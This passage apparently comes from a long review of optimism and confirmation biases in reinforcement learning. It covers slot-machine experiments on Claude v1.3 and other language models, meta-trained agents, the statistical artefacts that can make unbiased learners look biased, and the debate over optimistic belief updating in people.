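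It is also unclear whether choice made the difference. The prompt explained that points from someone else's visits did not count towards Claude's total, so a loss on those visits left the total unchanged as well as being uninformative about Claude's own decisions. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having someone else pick the machine while Claude keeps the points. The asymmetry would return if it depends on who receives the points, but not if it depends on who chooses the machine.

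The rates for Claude's own choices also changed between experiments, from 0.87 and 0.10 in the four casinos to 0.35 and 0.08 here. The implied estimate for the 25% machine fell from 74% to 59%. The experiments differed both in their payouts and in whether Claude had to keep track of several casinos at once, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The size of the asymmetry does not seem to be a fixed property of the model.

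### Agents trained on the same tasks

A language model might pick up an asymmetry from the human writing in its training data. To see whether the same patterns would appear without any text, Schubert and colleagues tested their meta-trained agents, which were small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained only on slot-machine tasks. At each step, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and a few numbers describing the situation, such as which casino it was in.

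At the start of every training episode, the researchers drew new winning probabilities for the machines, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so remembering a particular machine from earlier episodes did not help. For the first half of the 5,000 episodes, the training algorithm encouraged some random variation in the choices so that the network would not settle too early on a poor strategy.

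When the researchers tested the trained agents on the same three tasks as Claude, all three patterns appeared:

- With results for the chosen machine only, the version with two learning rates was almost certainly the better description, and the rate for good surprises was higher.
- With results for both machines, the agents showed a confirmation bias, stronger than Claude's.
- In forced-choice trials, a single learning rate fitted best, with an average probability of 0.85.

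The agents also learned faster and earned more than either Claude or the human participants. They were trained without any text, and in the third task only a pair of binary digits marked a choice as forced. The patterns in Claude's choices therefore need not come from imitating people.

Schubert and colleagues argue that the optimism bias "may not be a bias after all". Earlier research had found that networks trained in this way behave much like an ideal Bayesian learner, so they reason that if such a learner shows the asymmetry, it is rational in these tasks. This conclusion depends on the fitted rates describing how the networks really learn. The same numbers would appear if the networks weighed wins and losses equally but the fitting method produced unequal rates. The researchers acknowledge that some other process could be producing the pattern, though they add that human experiments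 had not yet supported such alternatives.

The experiments also leave open whether a language model would keep the asymmetry in a task where it does harm. In such a task, one machine could win 25% of the time and the other could always pay half the value of a win, so that the second is worth twice as much on average. An agent with Claude's learning rates from the first experiment would play the first machine too often, because a single win would outweigh five losses in a row. If Claude quickly settled on the second machine, that would suggest that how it learns adapts to the task or that the fitted rates were a poor description of its learning.

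### Other language models

The language-model results described above all come from one model. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran the four-casino task on 35 models, ten times each, as one of seven psychology experiments. Its optimism score is the learning rate for good surprises minus the rate for bad ones, scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 0 and the average person scores 1.

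They looked more closely at seven well-known models, including GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the largest Llama 2. All except text-bison, a version of Google's PaLM 2, showed a very strong asymmetry. High learning rates were also common, but the models did not revise their views quickly in every experiment. In another of the seven experiments, where the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities, all of these models gave far more weight to the starting odds than to the new evidence.

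CogBench provides little evidence about what causes the asymmetry. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested how a model's features affect some of its other scores, but not its optimism score. They found that larger models performed better overall, and that models trained with human feedback, a common form of post-training, were better at judging their own confidence. They also tested the largest Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat model, and they name risk-taking, patience and random exploration as behaviours in which the two differed markedly. They do not mention optimism, so post-training may not have changed it much in this case.

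The score is the difference between the two rates, but the agent's long-run estimate depends on their ratio. An agent with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 has a difference of 0.4 and will value a fair coin flip at 0.64. An agent with rates of 0.30 and 0.03 has a smaller difference, 0.27, but will value the same flip at 0.91. Ranking models by this score could therefore rank a less distorted model as more biased.

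Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five slot-machine tasks from research on people. During training, the models saw what every available machine would have paid. One version of the prompt listed the payouts neutrally, and the other added explicit comparisons between them. The experiment had 1,200 runs, 30 for each combination of model, task and prompt.

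The researchers sorted results by whether they confirmed or contradicted the model's choice, as Schubert and colleagues had done. With the neutral prompt, the average learning rates were 0.48 for confirming results and 0.17 for contradicting ones. With the comparisons, they were 0.51 and 0.18. Both gaps are well outside the margins of error, which were between 0.10 and 0.13, but they are considerably smaller than Claude's in the four casinos.

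An agent with rates like these would value two identical machines differently. Suppose both machines win half the time, and the agent happens to keep playing one of them while seeing the results of both. With the neutral-prompt rates, its estimate will average 0.74 for the machine it plays and 0.26 for the other. The average across the two machines stays at 0.50, the true win rate.

The table compares the fitted rates and gives the long-run estimate that each pair implies if the agent keeps playing a machine that wins 25% of the time.

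| Study and condition | Rate for good news about the chosen option | Rate for bad news about the chosen option | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues, people, win or nothing | 0.36 | 0.22 | 35% |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, people, win or lose | 0.45 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Schubert and colleagues, Claude v1.3, four casinos | 0.87 | 0.10 | 74% |
| Schubert and colleagues, Claude v1.3, own choices in mixed blocks | 0.35 | 0.08 | 59% |
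| Hayes and colleagues, four models, neutral prompt | 0.48 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Hayes and colleagues, four models, comparisons | 0.51 | 0.18 | 48% |

The results for the two groups of people and the four models in the last rows are fairly similar, and Claude in the four casinos is the outlier. However, the studies used different tasks and fitted somewhat different equations, so the differences between rows may not reflect differences between the learners. For instance, Hayes and colleagues allowed for a preference for whichever machine the prompt listed first, and found one that had about the same effect as adding 0.06 to that machine's estimate.

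### Good news compared with what?

Hayes and colleagues mainly studied a different bias, which complicates what counts as good news. In one of their tasks, machines paying about $15 and $18 always appeared together, as did machines paying about $27 and $30. After training, the models had to choose between machines from different pairs without seeing any further results. A model that had learned the amounts would prefer the $27 machine to the $18 one, while a model that had learned only which machine usually paid more in its pair would prefer the $18 one.

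The language models picked the machine with the better record in its original pair in 72% of these choices after the neutral prompt and 93% after the prompt with comparisons, whereas an agent that always maximised its payoff would have done so in 62.5%. The comparisons improved the models' choices within the original pairs but made their later choices across pairs worse.

The sign of a prediction error depends on how the agent codes the payout, which affects the measurement of asymmetric updating. If a model expects $25 from a machine and receives $27, the payout is better than expected in dollars. But if the other machine paid $30 on the same round, a model that codes each payout relative to the other machine's might treat the $27 as a loss. Hayes and colleagues therefore used equations that combine the two kinds of coding, with a weight of 0.13 on relative value for the neutral prompt and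 0.26 for the prompt with comparisons.

Even so, the two biases are hard to separate, because equations with unequal learning rates and no relative coding reproduced part of the preference for local winners. They did so because an agent that learns mostly from confirming results tends to repeat its choices, which favours machines that usually beat their neighbours. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) describes this repetition despite contrary evidence as a prominent consequence of unequal learning rates in people.

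Hayes and colleagues also tried the $15-to-$36 task on Gemma 7B, a base model with no post-training. After the prompt with comparisons, it picked local winners 91% of the time, almost as often as the chat models. So at least the bias towards relative value can arise from training on text prediction alone. They did not report separate learning rates for Gemma, so it is not known whether the asymmetry also arises before post-training.

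### The age of the models

Every language model in these experiments dates from early 2024 or before, so the results are a poor guide to the models of 2026. The newer models are more capable, and many reason at length before they answer. By contrast, Claude v1.3 had to respond with a letter, and Hayes and colleagues told their models "Do not explain why".

Reasoning before choosing could strongly affect the results of these experiments. Hayes and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing nearly eliminated the bias towards relative value. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that asking five models to reason step by step improved the accuracy of their stated probabilities by 9% on average. Neither result concerns the gap between learning rates. But a model that counts each machine's wins and losses before choosing can compare the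 averages directly, so an equation that updates one estimate at a time may be the wrong description of how it learns.

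## Why a gap between fitted learning rates may not be a bias

An agent that weighs good and bad news equally can still make choices that look biased under the standard fitting method. Godara showed this with a simulated Bayesian learner.

Before its first play, this learner treats every payout probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its estimate for a win-or-nothing machine is 1/2. A win moves the estimate to 2/3 and a loss moves it to 1/3, each a third of the way towards the outcome. After w wins in t plays, the estimate is (w + 1)/(t + 2). If the learner has won three times in four plays, its estimate is 4/6. Another win would raise it to 5/7 and a loss would lower it to 4/7, each a seventh of the way towards the outcome. This fraction is the learning rate. After t plays it is 1/(t + 3) for the next outcome, whether the news is good or bad, so it falls from 1/3 on the first play to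 1/13 on the eleventh and 1/26 on the twenty-fourth.

Godara then fitted the delta rule to such a learner's choices, using constant but separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The fitted rate was higher for good surprises than for bad ones when they came from the chosen machine, and higher for bad surprises than for good ones when they came from the rejected machine. An unbiased learner thus appeared to have both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias.

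An example shows how this can happen. Three learners see the same five outcomes from one machine and arrive at these estimates:

| Outcome | Bayesian learner | Constant rate of 1/3 for both | 1/3 for wins, 0.2 for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Win | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Loss | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Win | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Loss | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

If the estimate for the other machine is still 0.50, the learner with a constant rate of 1/3 now prefers that machine, while the other two learners stay with their current one. A learner with a lower constant rate would also stay, but its first win would have produced only a weak preference. The Bayesian learner forms a preference quickly and gives it up slowly. Constant rates imitate this best when the rate for losses is lower than the rate for wins. A high rate for wins does little harm to the fit later,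 because further wins on a favourite machine only give the agent more reason to stay.

Godara mathematically analyzes the case of two equally good machines whose payouts are both visible, and explains the result by how often agents switch between them. Confirmation bias reduces switching because it drives the two estimates apart, so a single outcome rarely reverses their order. Falling learning rates also reduce switching, because luck separates the estimates early on and later outcomes move them too little to close the gap. Godara demonstrated this with a learner whose rate was 0.1 for 25 trials and 0.01 after that. Switching dropped abruptly when the rate fell, then rose only slowly.

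He also compared several learners with people's choices in a 2017 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, using a score that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. A Bayesian learner averaged 22.1, a learner with separate rates for confirming and disconfirming news averaged 23.3, and a learner with a single constant rate averaged 24.6.

The Bayesian learner wins only narrowly. The penalties in these scores correspond to 24 choices per fit. Over those choices, the confirmation-bias learner made people's behaviour about 13 times as probable, on average, as the Bayesian learner did, but the penalty for its two extra parameters was a factor of 24. If it kept the same advantage per choice over 48 choices, the advantage would grow to about 180 and the penalty only to 48, so it would win. Godara suggests that a combination of bias and falling learning rates may describe people better,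 and does not conclude that they are Bayesian.

To separate the two explanations, he proposes adding a new machine at the end of the task. Suppose a learner has been playing one of two machines that both pay half the time. A Bayesian learner will value its favourite at about 0.50, whereas a learner with the learning rates Hayes and colleagues fitted under their neutral prompt will value it at 0.74. If the new machine pays 60% of the time, the Bayesian learner should switch to it and the biased learner should stay with its favourite.

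The test works only if the agent learns about the new machine without the same bias. Godara says the subject would need separate training on it. But a biased learner who trained by choosing the machine and seeing its payouts would come to value it at 0.81, and would then prefer it too. A researcher testing a language model could avoid this by stating the new machine's payout probability in the prompt.

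### Two readings of the meta-trained agents

Godara's result weakens the argument by Schubert and colleagues that the asymmetry is rational because their meta-trained agents approximate an ideal Bayesian learner. The winning probabilities in training were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a Bayesian learner that assumes this spread has equal learning rates. The closer the agents come to that ideal, the more likely their fitted asymmetry comes from the fitting method.

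The asymmetry could still be both real and useful if the networks fall short of the ideal. In the simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues, confirmation bias helped agents whose choices were noisy, and a small network may have some equivalent of that noise. The networks were also trained with a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward ten steps ahead counted for only 11% of an immediate one. An agent that discounts the future this heavily has little reason to try a machine it has rarely chosen just to learn about it, so it will repeat its choices more often even if its estimates are unbiased.

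The easiest way to decide between these readings would be to run an exact Bayesian learner through the same casinos and fit the same equations to its choices. If its fitted learning rates differed as much as the networks' do, the networks' gap would not be evidence of asymmetric updating.

Researchers could also give the frozen networks histories that contain the same outcomes in different orders. With three wins and three losses, a Bayesian learner's estimate is 0.50 whatever the order. A learner with a constant rate of 0.3 for both wins and losses ends at 0.28 if the losses come last and 0.72 if the wins come last. With rates of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, it ends at 0.60 and 0.78 respectively, both above one half. The networks do not output estimates, but researchers could infer them by pairing the machine with others whose records are well established. They could also test whether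 a loss changes the networks' choices less on the twentieth play than on the second, as it should if their learning rates fall.

Claude's choices in the casinos allow a similar check. Suppose Claude has had one win and two losses on one machine and has not tried the other. A Bayesian learner would estimate the first machine's chance of winning at 0.40 and the untried machine's at 0.50, so it would switch. The fitted rates of 0.87 and 0.10 imply that Claude would still prefer the first machine after one win and five losses. If Claude often kept choosing a machine after that many losses, falling learning rates cannot fully explain the gap, though a habit of repeating choices could.

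### Repetition mistaken for learning

Perseveration is a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of their outcomes. Repeating a choice after a win looks like strong learning from wins, and repeating it after a loss looks like weak learning from losses. If the fitted equation leaves out perseveration, the habit will therefore tend to appear as a difference in learning rates, as Katahira pointed out in 2018.

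The usual remedy is to add the habit to the equation. Each option gets a "choice trace" between 0 and 1, which moves towards 1 when the agent chooses the option and towards 0 when it does not. A parameter, φ, sets how strongly the traces affect the next choice. If φ is 1.5, and the trace is 1 for the option just chosen and 0 for the other, an agent that values both options equally will repeat its choice 82% of the time. With a softmax parameter of 5, the difference in traces has the same effect as a difference of 0.30 in value.

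In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated agents with a φ of 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.5 for both good and bad surprises. When the fitted equation had no choice trace, the fitted learning rates were clearly unequal. Fitting a hybrid equation, with both unequal rates and a choice trace, largely removed this false asymmetry. The hybrid equation still detected asymmetry when the agents' learning really was asymmetric.

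They then ran an online bandit experiment in which 143 people each completed one block where they saw only the chosen option's payout and another where they saw both payouts. Fitting the ordinary equation showed a positivity bias when people saw one payout and a confirmation bias when they saw both. Both biases disappeared with the hybrid equation, but only if its trace built up over several choices. The asymmetry remained when the trace recorded only the most recent choice.

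Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed two published datasets. In the data from Palminteri and colleagues' 2017 experiment, the positivity bias disappeared and the confirmation bias shrank considerably. In the data from Niv and colleagues' 2012 experiment, people had learned more from bad surprises than from good ones, and this asymmetry remained, so the hybrid equation does not remove every gap between learning rates.

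Palminteri replied in 2023 with *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, a reanalysis of nine experiments with 363 people and about 126,000 trials. Adding gradual perseveration to the model significantly reduced the estimated bias, but the bias remained in most of the experiments and in the combined data. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* had earlier argued that the bias is real because the same asymmetry appears across contexts and species. That evidence is weaker if the studies used similar equations, because a habit of repeating choices that many species share would then produce the same error in each study.

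The reply relied on the hybrid equation to separate habit from learning. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* (2025), Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran found that the equation does this only imperfectly. They fitted each participant's choices in ten experiments with a learner that had a habit but equal learning rates. They then simulated each learner 1,001 times and fitted the hybrid equation to the simulated choices. Because the learners had equal rates, any gap between the fitted rates had to be false, yet a confirmation bias appeared in nearly all the experiments.

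One cause was that the fitting method assumed φ was probably close to zero. This made the estimated habit too weak, so the fitted learning rates became unequal to account for the remaining repetition. Dropping the assumption reduced the false bias but did not remove it, because the experiments were too short. In simulations of one common task, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials without the assumption and about 100,000 with it, while most of these experiments had 200 to 400.

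Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared each experiment's observed gap with the gaps from simulated learners with no asymmetry. The number of experiments with a significant bias fell from six to five when they measured the bias as the difference between the learning rates, and from eight to four when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Across all ten experiments, the bias remained significant, with an average difference of about 0.1. So the human asymmetry looks real, but smaller and less consistent than the ordinary equation suggests.

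In their studies of language models, neither Schubert and colleagues nor Hayes and colleagues included a term for habit in their equations. Language models could have a habit of repeating choices, because they tend to repeat text from their prompts. In the casino task, every choice added a line naming the chosen machine, so a machine that Claude had played often also appeared more often in the prompt. A researcher could remove this difference by writing a history that mentions both machines equally often.

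Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that habit, like asymmetric learning, makes an agent settle on one of two equally good options and adapt slowly when a good option turns bad, so these behaviours do not help to tell the two apart. A choice between a safe option and a risky one with the same average payout is more useful, because in the study's simulations strong asymmetry made agents prefer the risky option, while habit made them prefer the safe one. The preference for risk appeared only when the asymmetry was larger than is typical in people, which limits the test's value in human experiments. But the gap of 0.77 between Claude's fitted rates is many times the human average, so the test may suit language models better.

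### What the agent expected at the start

Fitting a learning rate also requires an assumption about what payout the agent expected before its first play. Schubert and colleagues set the starting estimate for every slot machine to the average payout, and Hayes and colleagues set it to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model's actual starting estimate may be different, perhaps because its training text describes slot machines as a bad bet.

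Suppose an agent expects both machines to pay 20% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.3 for wins and losses alike. A first win raises its estimate from 0.20 to 0.44, which puts the machine 0.24 ahead of the other. A first loss lowers the estimate to 0.14, which puts the machine only 0.06 behind. A researcher who assumes a starting estimate of 0.50 would need a learning rate of 0.48 for wins and 0.12 for losses to produce the same differences. The researcher would therefore find a 4:1 asymmetry in an agent whose learning rates are equal, and would mistake its low starting expectations for an optimism bias. If the agent had started with high expectations, the same assumption would make it look pessimistic.

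This distortion is largest for the first few outcomes and fades as the agent gains experience. The researcher can estimate the starting value along with the other parameters, or begin the task with enough forced-choice trials on each machine that the starting value has little effect. Forced-choice trials are safer in short experiments, where it may be hard to distinguish a low starting value from a low learning rate for losses when fitting the model.

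### Payouts coded relative to the alternative

Hayes and colleagues found that language models partly judge a payout against what the other machine paid, which can also distort the fitted learning rates. Payouts in their task ranged from about $12 to $39. If a model chooses a machine that pays $30 and the rejected machine would have paid $27, these amounts are 0.67 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 for the lowest payout to 1 for the highest. With a weight of 0.26 on relative value, the average for the prompt with comparisons, the model codes them as 0.75 and 0.41. If both estimates started at 0.50, the $27 payout should have raised the estimate for the rejected machine, but the relative coding lowers it. An equation without relative coding fits this most closely by giving good news about the rejected machine a very low learning rate, which looks like confirmation bias.

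But their equations already allowed for relative coding, and the rates for confirming news were still nearly three times as high, so this kind of relative coding does not account for the whole gap in their data. It also cannot explain the gap in the first casino experiment, because Claude never saw what the other machine would have paid. Claude could still have judged each payout against the casino's average, which would change which payouts counted as good surprises.

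### Choices with almost no randomness

Both studies set the models' temperature to zero, which makes it harder to separate the learning rates from the softmax parameter. If an agent always picks the machine with the higher estimate, its choices show which estimate is higher but not by how much. With rates of 0.20 for wins and 0.03 for losses, one win on a machine outweighs five later losses but not six, if the other machine's estimate stays at 0.50. Claude's fitted rates give the same result, so an agent that learns quickly from wins and one that learns slowly could make identical choices after that win.

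The choice between them then depends on the method's other assumptions. Schubert and colleagues assumed in advance that the softmax parameter was probably low, averaging about 6 on the usual reading of their formula. With a parameter of 6 and a learning rate of 0.87, an agent has a 93% chance of staying after one win, which is close to a deterministic agent's certainty. With a learning rate of 0.20, the parameter would have to be about 26 to give the same chance, and their assumption made 26 about 40 times less likely than 6. The consistency of Claude's choices could therefore have made its fitted learning rate for wins too high.

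Hayes and colleagues did not make this assumption. Their average softmax parameter was about 20 during training, and their learning rate for confirming news was only 0.48. This fits the explanation, although their tasks and models also differed.

A better measure would use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible answer, where the developer makes these available. They show how strongly the model prefers a machine, even when it would always give the same answer. For a delta-rule learner, the preference in log-odds is the softmax parameter multiplied by the difference between the two estimates. If both estimates start at 0.5, the ratio of the preference after two wins to the preference after one equals 2 minus the learning rate for wins, whatever the softmax parameter. For example, if the preference is 1.0 after one win and 1.8 after two, the ratio is 1.8 and the learning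 rate is 0.2. The same calculation with one and two losses gives the learning rate for losses.

### Options abandoned after bad luck

When an agent sees payouts only from the machines it plays, its early luck determines what it can learn later. Suppose a Bayesian learner can choose between an unfamiliar machine that pays half the time and one it knows pays 45% of the time. If its first play of the unfamiliar machine loses, its estimate of that machine's payout rate falls to 0.33 and it never plays that machine again. If the first play wins, it keeps playing, and further experience corrects its overestimate. Across many such learners, the average estimate ends up no higher than 0.42, although each learner weighed every outcome correctly.

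The underestimates persist because nothing corrects them. Researchers might call these learners pessimistic based on their estimates but optimistic based on their choices. The learners who started with a win stayed through later losses, and the others ignored a machine that was better.

An equation that tracks each learner's history can in principle account for learning rates that fall with experience, but uneven sampling makes the fall harder to detect. Most late losses come from a machine that the agent has played many times, where even an unbiased learner changes its estimate very little. Late wins on such a machine provide little information about the learning rate because the agent would have kept playing it anyway. The estimated learning rate for wins therefore depends more on early play, when all learning is faster.

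Showing the payouts of both machines solves the sampling problem. Claude still showed a confirmation bias when Schubert and colleagues did this, so the bias cannot come only from machines that Claude stopped choosing. A learning rate that falls over time could still explain it, since Godara found the false bias in tasks with full feedback.

### Testing the method on simulated agents

Before interpreting a gap between learning rates, researchers should at least check their method with parameter recovery, in which they simulate agents with known learning rates, fit the equation to the simulated choices and compare the fitted rates with the true ones. For Claude's casinos, this would mean simulating agents with equal, mildly asymmetric and strongly asymmetric rates, each making 96 choices with almost no randomness.

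A method can consistently overestimate or underestimate the gap even when the true and recovered values are highly correlated. If a method added 0.1 to every agent's gap, the correlation would be perfect, but every unbiased agent would look optimistic. Sugawara and Katahira reported correlations between 0.75 and 0.98 for their parameters. Vidal-Perez and colleagues also looked at the average error and found that the usual method underestimated φ by 0.29 and overestimated the confirmation bias by 0.031.

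Model recovery tests whether the method can identify the right kind of learner. Researchers simulate choices from each candidate equation, fit all the candidates to each set of choices, and check whether the equation that generated the choices fits best. In Sugawara and Katahira's simulations it nearly always did. The exception was an agent that had both a habit and a confirmation bias and saw the payouts of both options. For that agent, the true equation did not fit significantly better than the others.

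Model recovery can only distinguish between the candidates it includes. It might perfectly distinguish one constant learning rate from two and still misdescribe a Bayesian learner, because neither candidate has falling rates. For language models, the candidates should include a Bayesian learner, a learner with equal rates and a habit, and an agent that compares the average payouts in its prompt. If the choices of any of these unbiased agents produced a gap like Claude's, Claude's gap could not count as evidence of bias without further tests.

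### What forced-choice trials rule out

Claude's asymmetry seemed to disappear when the prompt reported payouts from machines that someone else had played. This counts against any confound that would have produced the asymmetry in those trials too.

The fit only modestly favoured a single learning rate for other people's results. This is fairly weak evidence against two other explanations: that Claude judged payouts relative to the casino's average, and that the starting value was mistaken, which would distort the first outcome from a machine no matter who had played it. Deterministic choices make the comparison even less reliable, because a method that cannot estimate the learning rates precisely may miss a real difference between them.

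Abandoned machines are also a less likely explanation. The forced-choice trials kept supplying results from both machines, and the fitted rates for Claude's own choices in those blocks were still 0.35 and 0.08.

Habit would produce much the same pattern, so the missing asymmetry does not rule it out. Suppose the prompt reports that someone else lost on a machine. If that machine is Claude's favourite, habit will make Claude stay with it, so the loss will seem to have had little effect. If it is the other machine, habit will make Claude avoid it, so the loss will seem to have had a large effect. The forced-choice trials sampled both machines equally, so these errors should roughly cancel, as should those for wins. When Claude chose for itself, it mostly chose its favourite, so the errors would not cancel.

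Falling learning rates could produce the pattern in a similar way. Late in a block, a Bayesian learner will usually stay with its favourite machine after someone else loses on it or wins on the other one, which suggests low learning rates for both losses and wins. Researchers could look for this by sorting the forced-choice results by whether they supported Claude's existing preference. If the learning rate were higher for supporting results, the asymmetry would not depend on Claude having made the choice.

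Researchers could run an exact Bayesian learner through the same mixture of free and forced choices and fit the same three learning rates. If this learner showed a gap after free choices but not after forced ones, Claude's results would not be evidence that making a choice changes how a model learns.

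## How unbiased revisions of a probability can look biased

Asking for a probability before and after some news means researchers don't have to infer beliefs from choices. But it is hard to say how much an unbiased person or machine should revise the probability, and psychologists still disagree about whether the best-known evidence of optimistic updating is an artefact of how researchers measured it.

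### The belief-update task

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate how likely they were to experience each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw the event's base rate, meaning how often it happens to people in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated their own risk of each event again.

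The researchers sorted the trials by comparing the base rate with the participant's first estimate. If someone put her risk of cancer at 40% and learned that the average was 30%, this counted as good news. If she had said 10%, the same 30% counted as bad news. They then compared how far people moved their estimates towards the base rate after good and bad news.

Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Each extra point of error in the original estimate went with 0.72 extra points of revision after good news and 0.33 after bad news, and the good-news figure was higher in every participant. Participants remembered the good and bad base rates equally well. On half the trials, they estimated how likely the event was *not* to happen, so a general preference for low numbers could not explain the result.

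A person's own risk can differ from the base rate. A non-smoker who puts her risk of lung cancer well below the average has no reason to raise her estimate all the way to the average when she learns what it is. To show a bias, researchers need to know how much each participant should have revised their estimate.

### How the artefact could arise

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact. They compared people's revisions with those of a Bayesian, used simulations to show how the artefact could arise, and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own. They also concluded that no robust test for it yet existed.

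One of the critics' objections concerns how trials are sorted into good and bad news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, a reply to the critique, illustrate it with someone who puts her own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news, because robbery is rarer than she thought, but the researchers would count it as bad news because 30% is higher than her own 10%. A Bayesian in this model would keep her odds at one sixth of the average person's, so her estimate should fall to 6.7%. The researchers would record this correct revision as a move in the wrong direction.

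Even when good and bad news are sorted correctly, an unbiased person may revise by different amounts in response to each. Suppose the true average risk is 30%, so people who guessed it was 40% get good news and people who guessed it was 20% get bad news. Suppose also that each person's own odds stay at a fixed multiple of the average person's odds. The table shows how far a Bayesian would revise their estimate of their own risk.

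| Own odds compared with the average person's | Revision after good news | Revision after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Equal | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Double | 11.0 points | 12.8 points |

People who think they are safer than average will therefore look slightly optimistic, and people who think they are at greater risk will look pessimistic. In one simulation by Shah and colleagues, 93% of the simulated people considered themselves safer than average, and the results showed an apparent optimism bias.

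Random error in the first estimate can also create an asymmetry. Suppose a participant ignores the base rates, and each time she estimates a certain risk she is equally likely to answer 10%, 20% or 30%. The base rate is 25%. If her first answer is 30%, the trial counts as good news, and her second answer is on average 10 points lower. If her first answer is 10% or 20%, the trial counts as bad news, and her second answer is on average only 5 points higher. She seems to learn twice as much from good news as from bad, although she ignored both. If her answers had varied around 30% instead of 20%, the asymmetry would have run the other way. So people who underestimate their risks can appear to update optimistically even when they don't favor good news.

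When most of the events are rare, the limits of the probability scale can make unbiased revisions look optimistic. Suppose a bad event has a base rate of 20%, first estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and everyone moves their estimate halfway to the base rate. Estimates above 20% are too high by 40 points on average, while those below it are too low by only 10. The average revision is then 20 points after good news and 5 after bad news, even though everyone follows the same rule.

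For pleasant events, this artefact would look like pessimism, because learning that a pleasant event is rarer than expected is bad news. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* calls this a crucial prediction of the critique, and Shah and colleagues found pessimistic updating for pleasant events.

### The case for a real bias

Garrett and Sharot attributed that pessimism to the choice of events. They simulated 1,000 experiments with unbiased participants, using the mostly low base rates from Shah and colleagues' studies. Every experiment produced a significant false asymmetry, optimistic for unpleasant events and pessimistic for pleasant ones. When the base rates were centred on the middle of the scale, only 5% did, about as many as expected by chance. Some of the pleasant events, such as receiving a present, were also so likely that many people would give a first estimate near 100%,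 leaving little room to revise upwards.

Both sides therefore accept that rare events and a scale with fixed ends can produce a false asymmetry, but they disagree about whether this explains the original result. In the 2011 experiment the base rates ran from 10% to 70%, and participants were told to expect figures between 3% and 77%, which left similar room for error in both directions. The errors after good and bad news differed in size, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The gap between 0.72 and 0.33 is harder to explain this way, because those figures already relate each revision to the size of the error. Random error in the first estimates could still have affected both figures.

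Garrett and Sharot addressed the sorting problem by pointing to two earlier studies that had also asked participants for the average person's risk. The optimistic asymmetry remained when the researchers sorted trials by that estimate. Garrett and Sharot added that the original method misclassifies only a small number of trials. The number may depend on the events, since a quarter of the trials with neutral events in their 2023 experiment would have changed category.

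They also objected that the simulated people in the critique were unrealistic. In data from their own earlier study, the odds participants gave themselves averaged 1.12 times the odds they gave the average person, so most participants did not seem to think themselves much safer than average. But an average of ratios can mislead, because someone with half the average person's odds of one event and double the odds of another has an average ratio of 1.25, even though the two differences cancel. A better test compares each revision with the one Bayes' rule prescribes for that participant and event.

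In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, Kuzmanovic and Rigoux ran such a test with 27 people and 80 unpleasant events. Participants estimated the average person's risk and their own. They then saw a base rate and immediately estimated their own risk again, with all the earlier figures still on the screen. The researchers invented the base rates so that overestimates and underestimates would be about equally large.

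To calculate the Bayesian revision, they used the same formula as Shah and colleagues:

new odds for oneself = odds from the base rate × (old odds for oneself / old odds for the average person)

Someone who thinks the average risk is 20% and her own is 10% has odds of 1:4 for the average person and 1:9 for herself, so her odds are four ninths of the average. If the average risk turns out to be 30%, her new odds should be 3/7 × 4/9, or about 0.19, a probability of 16%.

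| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' average revision | 7.53 points | 6.45 points |
| Bayesian revision from the same starting estimates | 11.04 points | 11.97 points |
| Participants' revision as a share of the Bayesian one | 68% | 54% |

A Bayesian would have revised slightly more after bad news, but the participants revised more after good news. Correcting for the artefact therefore made the optimism bias look larger in this experiment. Participants also revised too little in both directions, which is called conservatism.

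Another possible explanation is that participants found the invented base rates less believable on bad-news trials, where they averaged 59%, than on good-news trials, where they averaged 34%. A person who doubts a figure should revise less. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux report that 60% of participants found some of the base rates odd. Random assignment does not make an inflated risk as believable as a deflated one, although Kuzmanovic and Rigoux argue that differences in certainty should cancel out because they assigned events to conditions at random. Asking participants how much they trusted each figure would have helped to settle the question.

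Garrett and Sharot tested pleasant events again with everyday examples. They asked 227 people which of 100 events had happened to them in the past month, then chose 54 whose frequencies centred on 50%. Another 142 people estimated how likely these events were to happen to them in the coming month. For unpleasant events, the average revision was 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad news. For pleasant events, it was 8.71 after good news and 7.79 after bad news.

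The second gap is much smaller. If a preference for good news and a tendency to revise downwards add together, the preference accounts for about 2.5 points in the raw averages and the tendency for about 1.6. After adjusting for the size of the errors and for memory, Garrett and Sharot found no significant difference between the two kinds of event. A downward tendency alone can't easily explain their result, because it would have produced pessimism about pleasant events.

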